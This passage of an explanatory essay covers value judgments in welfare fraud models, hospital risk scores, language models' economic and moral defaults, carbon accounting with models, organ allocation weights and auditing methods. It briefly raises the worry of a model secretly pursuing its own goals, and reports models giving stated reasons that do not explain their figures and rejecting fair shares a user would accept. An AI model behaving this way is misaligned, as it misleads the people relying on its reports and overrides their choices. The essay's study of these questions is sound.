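|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 30 | 40% | 20% | 20 | 2.0 |
| Strict ranking | 10 | 15% | 5% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Weighted shares | 30 | 36.3% | 23.7% | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| Weighted shares | 10 | 12.1% | 7.9% | 4.2 | 1.5 |

When there are fewer places to give out, strict ranking halves the percentage-point gap between women's and men's chances of getting one, but women go from being twice as likely as men to get a place to three times as likely. An official who looks at percentage points will think the disparity has shrunk, while a man on the waiting list will notice that the ratio has grown. With weighted shares, the ratio stays the same until one group has enough places for all its members.

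The ratio can be very sensitive to small changes when hardly anyone in one group is served. In one of Moon and Guha's examples, 40% of one population and 1% of another are served, a ratio of 40. Adding one percentage point to each cuts the ratio to about 20, though the gap is still 39 points.

They also tried both rules on data from shelters in a large North American city, putting families ahead of single adults. Refugee claimants were more likely than other people to be in families. If only 5% of the shelter population could get housing, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of everyone else, making refugee claimants 26% more likely to get housing. Weights of 70% for families and 30% for single adults, which Moon and Guha picked arbitrarily, reduced this advantage to 13%.

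Moon and Guha's result shows that a disparity can come from the decision to put families first, even with no prejudice in the data and no error in the scores. A large ratio doesn't show that strict ranking is unjust, though. If the people in high need would otherwise die, few would want to give their places to others to even out the odds. Moon and Guha also model a single round with fixed weights, whereas real services combine several rules and leave some discretion to staff.

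### Would better data fix this?

An engineer could reasonably say that most of this section has been about faults that someone could have fixed if they had noticed them. Smart Check had a badly chosen cut-off and unreliable labels, and the hospital software predicted the wrong thing.

Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would easily have stopped Smart Check from flagging too many people. A random sample of applications that trained staff all judged by the same standard would have been better training data than past investigations. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed during the pilot.

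More data can make a model worse if its target is only a stand-in for what people care about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of them. A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for that person, and anyone who reads the prediction as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that the person is more likely to commit one.

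Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that a model trained to predict a stand-in for the real outcome does better without an input if, once the other inputs are taken into account, that input tends to raise the stand-in and lower the real outcome, or the reverse. They tested this on data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, using two models that predicted cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, however many places were available. Extra inputs generally help, though, if the stand-in differs from the real outcome only by random noise.

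If prediction were perfect, Smart Check would flag exactly the applications worth investigating. With no wrongful flags, it would meet Amsterdam's fairness standard for every group at once. The false positive rate and the false discovery rate would no longer conflict, since both would be zero. This is a good reason to keep improving models.

The city would still have to decide whether to investigate people who forgot a form or only those who hid income. If 60% of one group and 47% of another really had made mistakes, it would have to decide whether it was fair to flag them at those rates when one group had a harder time with the paperwork. The council could also think that catching the 3% who commit fraud did not justify checking everyone.

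A hospital that could foresee every patient's costs and illnesses would still have to choose whether to rank patients by cost or by illness, and the two lists would differ. Better cost predictions would not have helped the Black patients, because the software's cost predictions were already about right. In the example with 30 places, the chances of 1, 1/3 and 0 already assume that everyone is in the correct group.

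### Compared with what?

When the city stopped using Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased. The city had tested them as a baseline for the model and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that returning to the old process was itself a decision. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose biases the city made no systematic attempt to correct.

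The case for written rules is strong. A caseworker who distrusts an applicant may not be able to say why, and another caseworker may trust the same applicant. With Smart Check, anyone who had the model could change one fact about an imaginary applicant and see whether the score changed. The city could also measure a bias in the model, try to remove it and find out within months that the attempt had failed. Gemeente Amsterdam (2023), the city government, opposed a ban on algorithms partly on the grounds that algorithms make it easier to justify decisions consistently.

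Experts who can override a rule don't necessarily correct its bias. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study could look at patients' records before enrolling them, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked those with the worst predicted health.

Discretion also has advantages. A caseworker's mistake affects the people whose cases they handle, while a bad cut-off affects every applicant in the city on the same day. A caseworker can listen to an explanation that doesn't fit any of the model's 15 inputs. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, worries that officials can "hide themselves behind digital walls". The city did keep people in the process. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate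 and a third would make the final decision. But these human checks bring back some of the discretion the model was meant to replace.

A written rule that people test seems better than discretion that nobody records, because its mistakes are easier to find and argue about. That doesn't mean Amsterdam should have kept its written rule, which did no better than the caseworkers in its pilot. Discretion can also be recorded. The city discovered its caseworkers' biases by checking their decisions, and it could do so every year without any model. It has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

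## What if a language model does the accounting?

Unlike Smart Check, a language model works from instructions in ordinary words. Such instructions always leave gaps, which the model fills with conventions that nobody wrote down.

Suppose Ana types, "Divide our £240 heating bill fairly. The rooms measure 20, 12 and 8 square metres." A spreadsheet can't do this until someone chooses between equal shares and shares by floor area. A language model will answer at once, and Ana may not notice that it made the choice for her. If she types "Work out what each of us owes" next month, it may choose differently.

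*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured the default preferences models use when instructions are incomplete and they answer without reasoning first. Every model tested avoided risk, but to such different degrees that the models would rank the same investments differently. If someone asks a model for a good investment without saying how much risk is acceptable, the answer depends on that model's default risk aversion.

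### The price of an hour

He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models whether a user should accept a sum of money for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They varied the sum from $1 to $25 and the user's location across 193 countries, and recorded the sum at which each model switched from refusing to accepting.

GLM-5.2 switched at an average of $1.10 per person per hour of waiting for African countries and $6.30 for European ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched at $13.10 and $20.70. By GLM-5.2's averages, keeping five people in Africa waiting for an hour costs less ($5.50) than keeping one person in Europe waiting that long ($6.30).

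This is a weighting with a respectable basis. Economists often value people's time by what they could have earned, and average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Voters can object to that rule if a transport planner writes it into a manual, but the models applied something close to it when told only the user's country.

Rewording the question could also change the values. Under two wordings, Mistral Large 3's averages for the continents ranged from $9 to $18. Under a third, its figure was $25 for all 193 countries. That was the maximum possible, so the model may simply have refused every offer.

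### What counts as a fair share?

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared models with people on a different problem, which was sharing out things that can't be split. In their main scenario, four pirates divide ten items of treasure. One pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and could judge a share by any of three standards:

- *Proportionality* requires the share to be worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59.
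- *Envy-freeness* requires that the pirate wouldn't prefer anyone else's share. If this pirate has $73 worth and another has items that this pirate values at $101, the share is proportional but not envy-free.
- The *maximin share* is the most the pirate could be sure of by sorting the items into four piles and taking the worst one. With these items the worst pile can't be worth more than $55, so a share worth $57 meets this standard but isn't proportional.

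Envy-freeness is the strictest of the three, and often no division achieves it.

Han and colleagues took an existing set of answers from 150 people, who had each judged ten allocations, and put the same questions in the same order to seven models, collecting about 1,500 answers from each. Some versions of the questions showed only the pirate's own share, and others showed everyone's. Some asked whether the share was acceptable, while others offered a swap, and refusing it counted as a sign that the share was fair.

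The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time. Phi-4, a small model, did best, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, scored 61%. People also disagreed with one another, so no model could have matched them all. But even when compared with the most common human answer to each question, the models agreed between 60% and 82% of the time.

Most models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did, but they were less likely to accept shares that met only a weaker standard. People accepted those shares about half the time, and the most advanced models almost never did. A model that negotiates for someone could therefore turn down a deal that the person would have taken.

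The way the researchers posed the question mattered as well. The table gives the percentage of shares judged fair under each condition:

| | Own share shown | All shares shown | "Is it acceptable?" | "Would you swap?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 86 | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 | 36 | 69 | 63 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

People changed their answers more than any of these models when the question switched from acceptability to swapping, so human standards are unstable too. But DeepSeek-R1's answers moved in the opposite direction to people's, which would be hard for a user to anticipate. Replacing the word "acceptable" with "fair" also made models accept fewer shares.

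Han and colleagues then had another model classify the written reasoning of three of the models. The reasoning was mostly about proportionality when these models were shown only their own share and mostly about their own gain when they could swap, though nobody had told them to use either standard.

Further training on the human answers didn't fix this. Phi-4 learned to give the most common answer instead of telling fair shares from unfair ones, and Gemma 3's accuracy fell by more than 40% on the swapping questions. Han and colleagues blame the small amount of human data and don't rule out that such training could work with more.

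The experiment covers only part of fairness. The human participants came mostly from the United States and Canada, and the models judged their own shares instead of dividing things among others. None of the standards accounts for need.

### Do models value some lives more than others?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the weights that models put on people's lives. They made each model choose, many times over, between pairs of outcomes such as saving a number of lives in one country or another number in a different country. From the choices they fitted a curve for each country:

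U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here U is how highly the model ranks saving *N* lives, and *a* and *b* are the numbers that best fit its choices. Suppose *a* is 1 for both the United States and Japan, while *b* is 0 for the United States and 2.3 for Japan. Ten American lives then score ln 10 = 2.3, the same as one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues estimated about this rate for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They note that GPT-4o may deny any such preference if asked directly.

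In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the ranking appeared because the model had no way to decline. They gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle for every pair of countries. When they gave it a four-point scale with no middle, it ranked the countries again.

That is good evidence that GPT-4o has no settled view about whose life is worth more. It is less reassuring for anyone who uses a model to allocate things. An authority that can pay for only one rescue project has to choose, and unless it draws lots, whatever the model uses to break ties will determine who gets help.

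Two teams have since tested newer models. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A model with consistent values should never become less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improves. On average, the models passed this test in 59.5% of cases. GPT-5.4 passed in 41% when it answered directly and 59% when it reasoned first, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 54% and 74%. The test is severe because one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, and most of the choices did move in the right direction. Consistency was highest on questions about lives and species, where models that reasoned first passed 89% of the time, and far lower on religion and personal freedom. Models' values may therefore be more stable on lives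 than on other subjects.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that seven models' choices about lives and policies were consistent enough to predict about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time.

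The rankings therefore don't seem to motivate the models. This matters a lot if the worry is that a model will secretly work towards its own goals, but less for allocation, where the model's job is to choose between outcomes, as it did when the researchers elicited the rankings.

### Beef recorded as tofu

Companies already use language models in their carbon accounts. A company that buys thousands of different things rarely has emissions figures from every supplier, so it matches each purchase to an *emission factor*, a published estimate of the emissions per kilogram or per dollar of something similar.

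Watershed, a carbon accounting company, sells a tool in which one language model picks the emission factor and another scores the match. Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues (2026), who work there, report in the supplement to *Evaluation Criteria for AI-Assisted Product Carbon Footprinting Systems* that the tool picked a factor experts accepted 91.2% of the time when descriptions were clear. The rate was 59.7% when descriptions were vague, such as "plastic part".

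An early version often matched meat products such as packaged beef to non-meat entries such as tofu, because its written criteria unintentionally made the degree of processing seem more important than the kind of food. Suppose, with invented figures, that beef emits 30 kg of CO2 equivalent per kilogram and tofu emits 2 kg. A caterer that bought 10 tonnes of beef would then have reported 20 tonnes of emissions instead of 300. Watershed's staff revised the criteria, and the results improved substantially.

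That was plainly a mistake, but other differences are not. Experts accepted more than one factor for about 35% of the test items, so two companies could report different totals for the same purchases without either being wrong. The tool can also give different answers for the same material. Watershed ran it ten times on each of 258 materials. When the description was the exact name of a database entry, it gave the same answer every time. For materials with poor matches, it gave two different answers on average.

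Writing a convention down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Emission Factor Recommendation for Life Cycle Assessments with Generative AI*, by Balaji, Ebrahimi and colleagues, describes a similar tool built at Amazon with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Reviewers accepted the tool's top choice for 93.5% of 2,159 invoices from the City of Austin in Texas, though they saw only the options it had shortlisted, which may have raised the figure. For recipe ingredients, the figure was 71%. The researchers had told the model to answer "no match" if an emission factor left out any step in making the product, but it still matched wine to grapes. About 93% of its errors on ingredients came from picking a factor when it should have picked none.

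People aren't reliable at this either. One of Balaji's co-authors, who was new to the work, matched 55 items by hand, then rechecked some of them and disagreed with 40% of the earlier choices. Trained reviewers did much better and agreed with one another on the ingredients about 95% of the time.

Wording also affects models that score or judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models with a pair of scoring prompts that meant the same thing, and some verdicts changed with the wording. The paper concludes that the judge is the model and the prompt together, so an account that names only the model doesn't fully describe the method.

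One remedy is to average several scores. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers submitted each proposal to each model up to ten times, rewording the prompt each time, and combined the scores. This should even out the effects of wording, but it won't remove a judgment that every prompt leaves to the model, such as how far to favour a safe project over a risky one.

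### Asking the model to show its conventions

A model could also help. Ana could ask it to list every reasonable way to split the heating bill, say which one it used, and work out the result under each of the others. Few human accountants would do that for every figure in a company's books, but a model can do it cheaply. Balaji and colleagues' tool cost about 1.2 cents per item for one of its two kinds of factor. At that price, a company could match 10,000 purchases under three conventions for about $360. Matching them once by hand, at the speed of the co-author who did so, would take more than 700 hours.

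Han and colleagues likewise advise designers to have a model report the criterion it applied along with its recommendation. Such a report would put the conditional defence into practice, since readers could see the figure under convention C and under its rivals.

But the list will contain only the conventions that the model identifies. If it includes only equal shares and floor area, Ana may not think to ask who works from home all day with the heating on. A model trained on a great deal of accounting text will probably suggest options that a tired accountant would miss, so the list is valuable even if incomplete.

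### Does the stated reason explain the figure?

A model might also give a reason that had little to do with how it reached the figure. Asking for the reason can itself change the figure, so the user may get a good explanation for a different figure from the one the model would otherwise have given. When Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters, requiring an explanation before the rating greatly shifted some of the cultural preferences implied by the ratings.

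Models can also estimate a product's total emissions well without getting the steps right. Krishna Rao and other Watershed researchers built *PCFBench* (2026) to test how well eight leading models estimate the emissions from making a product. No model was best at everything. The strongest came within a factor of two of the declared total for 77% of products, but when models built the estimate step by step, the share fell to between 37% and 58%. Many of the step-by-step estimates also violated conservation of mass. Trellis' *Why AI carbon footprinting tools are prone to misleading results* gives the example of an electronics maker that looks for a new supplier for one component because its emissions estimate is wrong.

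These results mean that a sensible total is poor evidence for the breakdown beneath it, and that we can't rely on the breakdown to show how the model got the total, even if it looks plausible. They don't prove that stated reasons are usually false. Human experts have a similar problem, since people often decide first and find reasons afterwards.

A more reliable arrangement is for the model to propose a rule and for ordinary software to apply it. If the model writes "split by floor area" and a spreadsheet does the division, the figure comes from the stated reason, and Ben can check it. A second Watershed product does part of this by using fixed arithmetic to check that masses and units add up.

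Software can't determine what "plastic part" means, though, so some steps will still depend on the model's interpretation. Independent checks help with those steps. When Watershed had a separate model review the matches, 0.3% of the highly rated ones were wrong, compared with 2.1% when a model rated its own choices.

Users can also test a stated reason by changing the facts it mentions. If the model's stated reason for its split of the £240 is floor area, Ana can tell it that Chloe's room measures 16 square metres instead of 8. Chloe's share should rise from £48 to £80, and if it doesn't, floor area did not determine the figure.

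## If no account is neutral, is one as good as another?

Someone who accepts that GDP, carbon accounts and risk scores all rest on value judgments might conclude that it doesn't matter which account we use, or that the choice only shows who has power. The argument goes like this:

1. Every account rests on value judgments.
2. No value judgment is better founded than any other.
3. So no account is better founded than any other.

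Statement 3 doesn't follow from statement 1 alone. Every medical diagnosis relies on observations that could be mistaken, but a diagnosis from a blood test is still better than a guess. The sceptic also needs statement 2, an ethical claim that no study of accounting could establish.

Even statement 2 isn't quite enough, because accounts also contain facts. If Ana records the £240 heating bill as £420, her account is worse than Ben's correct one, whatever either of them thinks is fair.

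Statement 2 is also a problem for anyone who uses the argument to criticise the powerful. Tinker attacks accountants for standing by while injustices happen. If no value judgment is better founded than another, his judgment that these are injustices is no better founded than the judgment that they are acceptable.

### Can one value judgment be better than another?

Moral realists think that some value judgments are true whatever anyone believes about them. On this view, "a month of health matters more to someone who has had few" is true or false, so statement 2 is wrong. Realists have to explain how we could find out whether it is true, given how long people have disagreed.

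Constructivists think that a value judgment is correct if people would accept it after reasoning together on fair terms. The American political philosopher John Rawls is the best-known example. Constructivists also reject statement 2, because people reasoning this way would rule out some judgments, but they might never choose between a weight of 1 and a weight of 1.5.

Subjectivists think that value judgments express or report people's attitudes, and that nothing makes one attitude correct for everybody. This view gives the sceptic the most support, but a subjectivist can still say that a judgment rests on a factual mistake or conflicts with the person's other beliefs. Suppose an official gives Clinic B's patients no extra weight because she thinks they will recover anyway. If the records show that they won't, her own values are enough to give her a reason to change the weight.

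Alexandrova quotes a useful reply by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to the common argument that facts can't support values because no value judgment follows logically from any set of facts. Anderson points out that no scientific theory follows logically from its evidence either, yet we still treat evidence as relevant to theories. A subjectivist may answer that a theory is at least about something outside our heads. That seems fair, but it doesn't rescue statement 2, because the official with the wrong idea about recovery has still made a less well-founded judgment than a colleague who read the records.

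### Four tests

People who disagree about all this can still agree on some ways to criticise an account.

One way to compare accounts is to check whether they treat like cases alike. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ allocation, the American transplant network in 1995 ranked lung patients by time spent waiting but added 90 days for anyone with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. If these patients got the extra days because they die sooner, patients with any other disease that kills as quickly should have got them too. A later formula, the Lung Allocation Score, instead estimated each patient's survival with and without a transplant.

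An account can be judged by whether it fits its declared purpose. The Lung Allocation Score was meant to balance the risk of dying on the waiting list against survival after a transplant. But when the transplant network reviewed its old lung policy, it found that the distance between donor and recipient had carried 81% of the weight, according to a presentation from Optum Health Education (2022). Distance matters medically, because lungs don't last long outside the body, but it probably should not have carried that much weight in a policy with that purpose.

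One test of an account is whether its answer survives reasonable changes to its conventions. Before the current lung allocation score took effect, the US transplant network put a tool online that let anyone change the weights and see how the order of patients changed (Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, *Changes in Lung Allocation*, 2021). If the same patient comes first under every weighting that anyone seriously proposes, the dispute over weights doesn't affect that patient.

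One way to compare accounts is to ask whether the people who lose under them can be given a reason they could accept. Someone with a small chest can use few donors' lungs. The 2026 change to the lung score took points from such patients and gave more to those near the donor's hospital. HRSA's reason was that shorter journeys would simplify allocation and mean fewer organs going to patients out of turn. A patient who loses points could accept that reason, if it is true, because everyone on the list benefits from a system that hospitals follow. A short patient could not accept a preference for tall people as a reason.

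Subjectivists may have the most doubts about this last test, since someone who doesn't care what the losers think has no obvious reason to apply it. But they can accept it on practical grounds, because people who have to live under an account and can't see why they should will try to get around it or get rid of it.

The tests rule out some accounts without identifying a single best one. If Ana proposes to divide the heating bill alphabetically, with the first name paying nothing, she will struggle to justify it to Ben and Chloe. Equal shares and shares by floor area are both much easier to justify. Some ways of splitting the bill are therefore better than others, even though the sceptic is right that there may be no uniquely correct one.

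### Alexandrova's three rules

Alexandrova argues that research on well-being can be objective without being value-free, and proposes three rules for it:

1. Make the value judgments behind each measure explicit.
2. Check whether the finding holds under the rival views of what matters.
3. If it doesn't, consult the people concerned.

The first rule can be harder to follow than it sounds. Some researchers measure children's well-being with an index that combines infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. Nobody thinks these statistics are well-being itself, but the researchers often don't say what well-being is. Alexandrova considers this omission a failure of objectivity.

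The second rule sometimes settles the question, and Alexandrova calls this objectivity "on the cheap". If a childhood condition helps people grow up happier, healthier and closer to others, it counts as good on nearly any view. But Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that high income improves how people rate their lives without improving their day-to-day emotions. So whether economic growth makes people better off depends on which of the two we measure.

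For such cases Alexandrova suggests a version of deliberative polling, in which a group hears from experts, discusses the options and then tries to agree. The group would include scholars with different theories of well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use it, and a representative sample of the people it will affect. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she writes that public justifiability of this kind is "as much objectivity as can be expected".

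Her main example comes from Britain, where the Office for National Statistics asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what a measure of national well-being should include. The resulting measure combined happiness and life satisfaction with factors such as life expectancy and educational achievement. The office made an honest attempt to hear different views, but most people took part through an online questionnaire, so it heard mainly from those who chose to reply.

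In the master's thesis *Representation-Affecting Claims*, Anton Gost (2023) agrees with her proposal but not with her argument for it. Gost points out that her rules apply only to claims that presuppose a value judgment, and people disagree about which claims do. Some scientists would also rather not admit to making such claims. The Treasury economist who thought that "evaluation" simply means cost-benefit analysis would see no value judgment there, and so would never apply the rules. Gost also asks why researchers should consult members of the public when voters have already elected representatives.

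The first objection is serious. Gost instead looks at consequences, and worries about any definition that makes policymakers more likely to overlook people's "legitimate and relevant interests". This helps because one can ask who loses from a definition without first getting its author to admit to a value judgment. But people also disagree about which interests are legitimate, so some of the difficulty remains.

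Besser, reviewing Alexandrova's book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, is more sympathetic but suspects that some readers will think she hands disputes over to politics too quickly. A realist would say so. A well-informed group can agree on something that is wrong, and its agreement gives the losers more reason to respect the decision than to believe it is right.

Alexandrova admits that these exercises are expensive, difficult and "uncertain in their fruitfulness". They make more sense for a national statistic or a transplant formula than for every figure in a company's accounts.

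### Who should choose the conventions?

Expert boards can see consequences that other people miss. The transplant network's Lung Committee had statistical modelling suggesting that moving points to distance would lead to more deaths among hard-to-match patients. But experts can also overlook their own value judgments. Experts negotiated the old lung policy and learned only from a later review that distance made up 81% of it.

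Legislatures have an authority that experts lack, because voters can remove legislators. When New York put a 20-year period for methane into its climate law, it settled a question about values in public. But legislatures often agree on aims without saying how much of one to give up for another. American transplant law and its regulations, for example, call for organs to do as much good as possible and to be distributed fairly, but the text doesn't specify how to trade one aim against the other, and no one could work it out from the wording.

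Affected people know things about their lives that a score leaves out. Alexandrova said in Hear This Idea's *Anna Alexandrova on Measuring Well-Being and Alternatives to Technocracy* that a life satisfaction score summarises "how well you think you're doing", which is different from what you think matters. It is hard to decide who counts as affected and how much weight each person's answer should get.

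The transplant network ran into this problem in early 2022, when it asked people to help set the weights for a new kidney score. It used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which turns comparisons between pairs into weights. Participants saw two imaginary patients at a time, such as one who could no longer have dialysis and one who lived near the donor's hospital, and said which should have priority and how strongly, from 1 (equal) to 9.

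Suppose someone thinks urgency is twice as important as being a child, and being a child is three times as important as living nearby. Urgency should then be 2 × 3 = 6 times as important as living nearby, and the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the same person says that urgency is only twice as important as living nearby, the answers contradict each other. The usual calculation still produces compromise weights of about 48%, 35% and 17%. These look as precise as the first set, though no weights could fit all three answers.

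In *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, Larkin (2022) reports 431 participants, of whom about 65% worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients (a group that included recipients' relatives) and 1% were members of the general public or "other". Participants gave the most weight to medical urgency and the least to living nearby, but the weights varied between groups. Larkin warned the committee that this was not a public opinion survey.

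The report gave the totals in two ways. Counting every person equally gave hospital staff most of the influence. Counting the six groups equally gave about four people from the general public as much influence as about 280 hospital staff, so each of the four counted roughly 65 times as much as a staff member. Neither method is obviously right, and the participants couldn't settle which to use, because the network had to decide how to count their answers before it knew what they had chosen.

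*Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), a post on the Market Design blog, objects that such weights come from interested parties and that the method only aggregates opinions. That is a good reason not to apply the weights automatically, and the network didn't plan to. The committee was going to choose some options for modelling first, then put a proposal out for public comment.

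Some evidence suggests that the approach works. In the abstract for a talk about these exercises, Alcorn says that early modelling projected over a third fewer deaths on the waiting list and easier placement of organs. The lung score has been in use since 2023, and *Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent* reports that early national analyses suggest it improved access for some groups who had been at a disadvantage. Better predictions and the end of hard geographical limits may have contributed as much to these gains as asking people for weights did.

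Showing several accounts side by side lets people see a trade-off without first agreeing on how to make it. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a simulator that cut the time to simulate a year of kidney allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. The researchers ran 50,000 simulations and highlighted four policies that balance the aims of allocation differently. A committee can compare these to see what it would give up by choosing each.

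But when a kidney becomes available, only one policy can decide who gets it. The British well-being measure had the same limitation. It started with 41 headline indicators, and ministers whose policies would raise some and lower others would have to decide for themselves how much each one mattered.

None of the four should do the job alone. A sensible order might be for a legislature to set the aims, experts to show how different weights would change the results, and affected people to say which results they could accept. Someone accountable then has to choose and publish the reasons.

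### Does admitting to value judgments invite interference?

Statisticians have good reason to dislike the claim that no account is neutral. If they admit that GDP rests on value judgments, a minister unhappy with the latest figure may reply that the government's values are as good as theirs. "We only measure" is a simple defence against such pressure. The savings and loan scandal supports Solomons's warning about rigged speedometers.

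The lung score is a partial test of the worry, though it is a formula for allocating organs and not an official statistic. Its weights were public, and its designers openly described them as a balance between competing aims. In November 2025 the network's board changed the weights against the unanimous advice of its own Lung Committee. In a letter supported by 17 other patient groups, Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) asked why the board had overridden the experts and whether the public would get to comment. The change took effect in May 2026, before the public comment period ended in July. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* reports that the agency told the network to pause new work on such scores until it had dealt with organs being allocated out of turn, so the kidney exercise has had no policy to inform.

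Whether this was interference is open to dispute. The board is responsible for the system, and committees can be wrong. Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution of the network, first criticised the change, then partly came round to it in a comment that HRSA published. Sinha thought more weight on distance might give hospitals less reason to keep patients on the list until they were extremely ill, so patients could live longer overall, even if more died waiting at first. Sinha also pointed out that the board had cut the other weights in proportion, so their balance with one another stayed the same. The patient groups' February letter had already questioned the reason for the change, arguing that the problem of lungs going to patients out of turn had largely resolved itself. Better data could settle much of this disagreement.

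Publishing the weights didn't stop the board from changing them, and may have made it easier, since a published weight is simple to adjust. But everyone could see what had changed. Patients could say which points they had lost, and by the summer nearly 350 people had sent in comments through the Lung Transplant Foundation's website. Nobody could have campaigned in the same way about the 81% in the old policy, because hardly anyone knew about it.

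A value judgment is also harder to defend if it was hidden. A statistical office that has always claimed to have no conventions looks dishonest when a minister points one out. An office that has published its reasons for leaving out unpaid childcare can repeat them and ask the minister for reasons too. Publishing the reasons seems the better defence, although admitting to some value judgments could make people trust the rest of the figures less. The lung dispute doesn't show how large that effect would be.

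Statisticians can also protect a figure by controlling how it changes. When GDP became a poor measure of Irish incomes, the statistics office published a second total and kept GDP unchanged, so readers could still follow the old series. An office can also commit to changing its conventions only on fixed dates, after consultation, and never in response to a particular result.

Exceptions can weaken such a commitment. The transplant network normally asked for public comment before a major change, but its rules let the board skip that step in an emergency. The critics complained that the board had never shown there was an emergency.

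## What should an audit of an AI allocation system examine?

Auditors of an AI allocation system can check three things. A code audit checks whether the software does what its documentation describes. An outcome audit measures who gains and who loses. A conventions audit identifies what the designers chose, what they could have chosen instead, and who decided.

Suppose a city has four flats for ten homeless applicants. Its software gives each applicant one point per emergency room visit in the past year and offers the flats to the four highest scorers. The software works as specified, so a code auditor will recalculate the scores and report no fault. An outcome auditor who compares women with men may find no gap if both visit emergency rooms equally often. If there is a gap, the auditor can report its size but can't call it a fault without a view of what the flats are for. A conventions auditor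 will ask why the city counts visits and not illness, but can't tell from the documents whether the choice matters, because the same four people might get the flats either way.

The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would probably have passed a code audit. They found its bias with an outcome audit, then traced the bias to the target variable with a conventions audit, in which they trained models on other targets.

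### Sensitivity auditing

The best-developed method for a conventions audit comes from people who study the models that governments use in policy. Its starting point is sensitivity analysis, which varies a model's uncertain inputs to find out which of them do most to change the result. Saltelli and Puy (2022), in *What Can Mathematical Modelling Contribute to a Sociology of Quantification?*, treat this as a test of whether the method is sound. Sensitivity auditing goes further and asks whether the figure is fair and answers the right question. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, set out its seven rules:

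1. Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics. People are reluctant to criticise a large model, so an auditor should ask whether it is bigger than the evidence or the purpose justifies.
2. Hunt for assumptions. Many are implicit, and modellers who have worked on something for years may have forgotten them.
3. Detect "garbage in, garbage out". Someone may have hidden uncertainty to make a result look crisp, or exaggerated it to discredit a regulator.
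4. Find the sensitive assumptions before opponents do. Nicholas Stern ran a sensitivity analysis of his estimate of the cost of climate change only after critics had attacked it.
5. Aim for transparency, including documentation that outsiders can follow.
6. "Do the right sums, not just the sums right." The auditor asks who might lose, and whether the model leaves out what matters to them.
7. Carry out thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses, and discuss the results.

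Lo Piano and colleagues apply the rules to PISA, the OECD test of 15-year-olds used to rank countries. Under the third rule, they object that the organisers report uncertainty only as a standard error for each country's score. Schools in some countries had left out more than 5% of pupils, such as recent immigrants, and these exclusions could move a country's rank by much more than that error would. Under the sixth rule, they object that the test treats education as a means to economic growth. A country could accept the statistical criticism but reject the second, which depends on a view of what schools are for.

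The rules set no threshold for passing, and two careful auditors could follow them and reach different verdicts. Lo Piano and colleagues accept that someone has to choose which inputs to treat as uncertain and what range to test for each, and that people can contest those choices too.

### Ten applicants and four flats

In a multiverse analysis, which applies the seventh rule in full, the auditor lists the defensible options for each disputed choice and reruns the system under every combination.

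Suppose people in the city dispute three choices: whether to measure need by emergency visits or by a doctor's illness score, whether to give households with children three extra points, and whether to add a point for each year of waiting. Each choice has two options, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations to run.

| Applicant | Emergency visits | Illness score | Children | Years waiting | Runs that select them |
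|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 9 | 9 | No | 3 | 8 |
| Beth | 8 | 10 | Yes | 1 | 8 |
| Carl | 9 | 3 | No | 0 | 3 |
| Dina | 3 | 8 | No | 1 | 3 |
| Eve | 6 | 4 | Yes | 1 | 2 |
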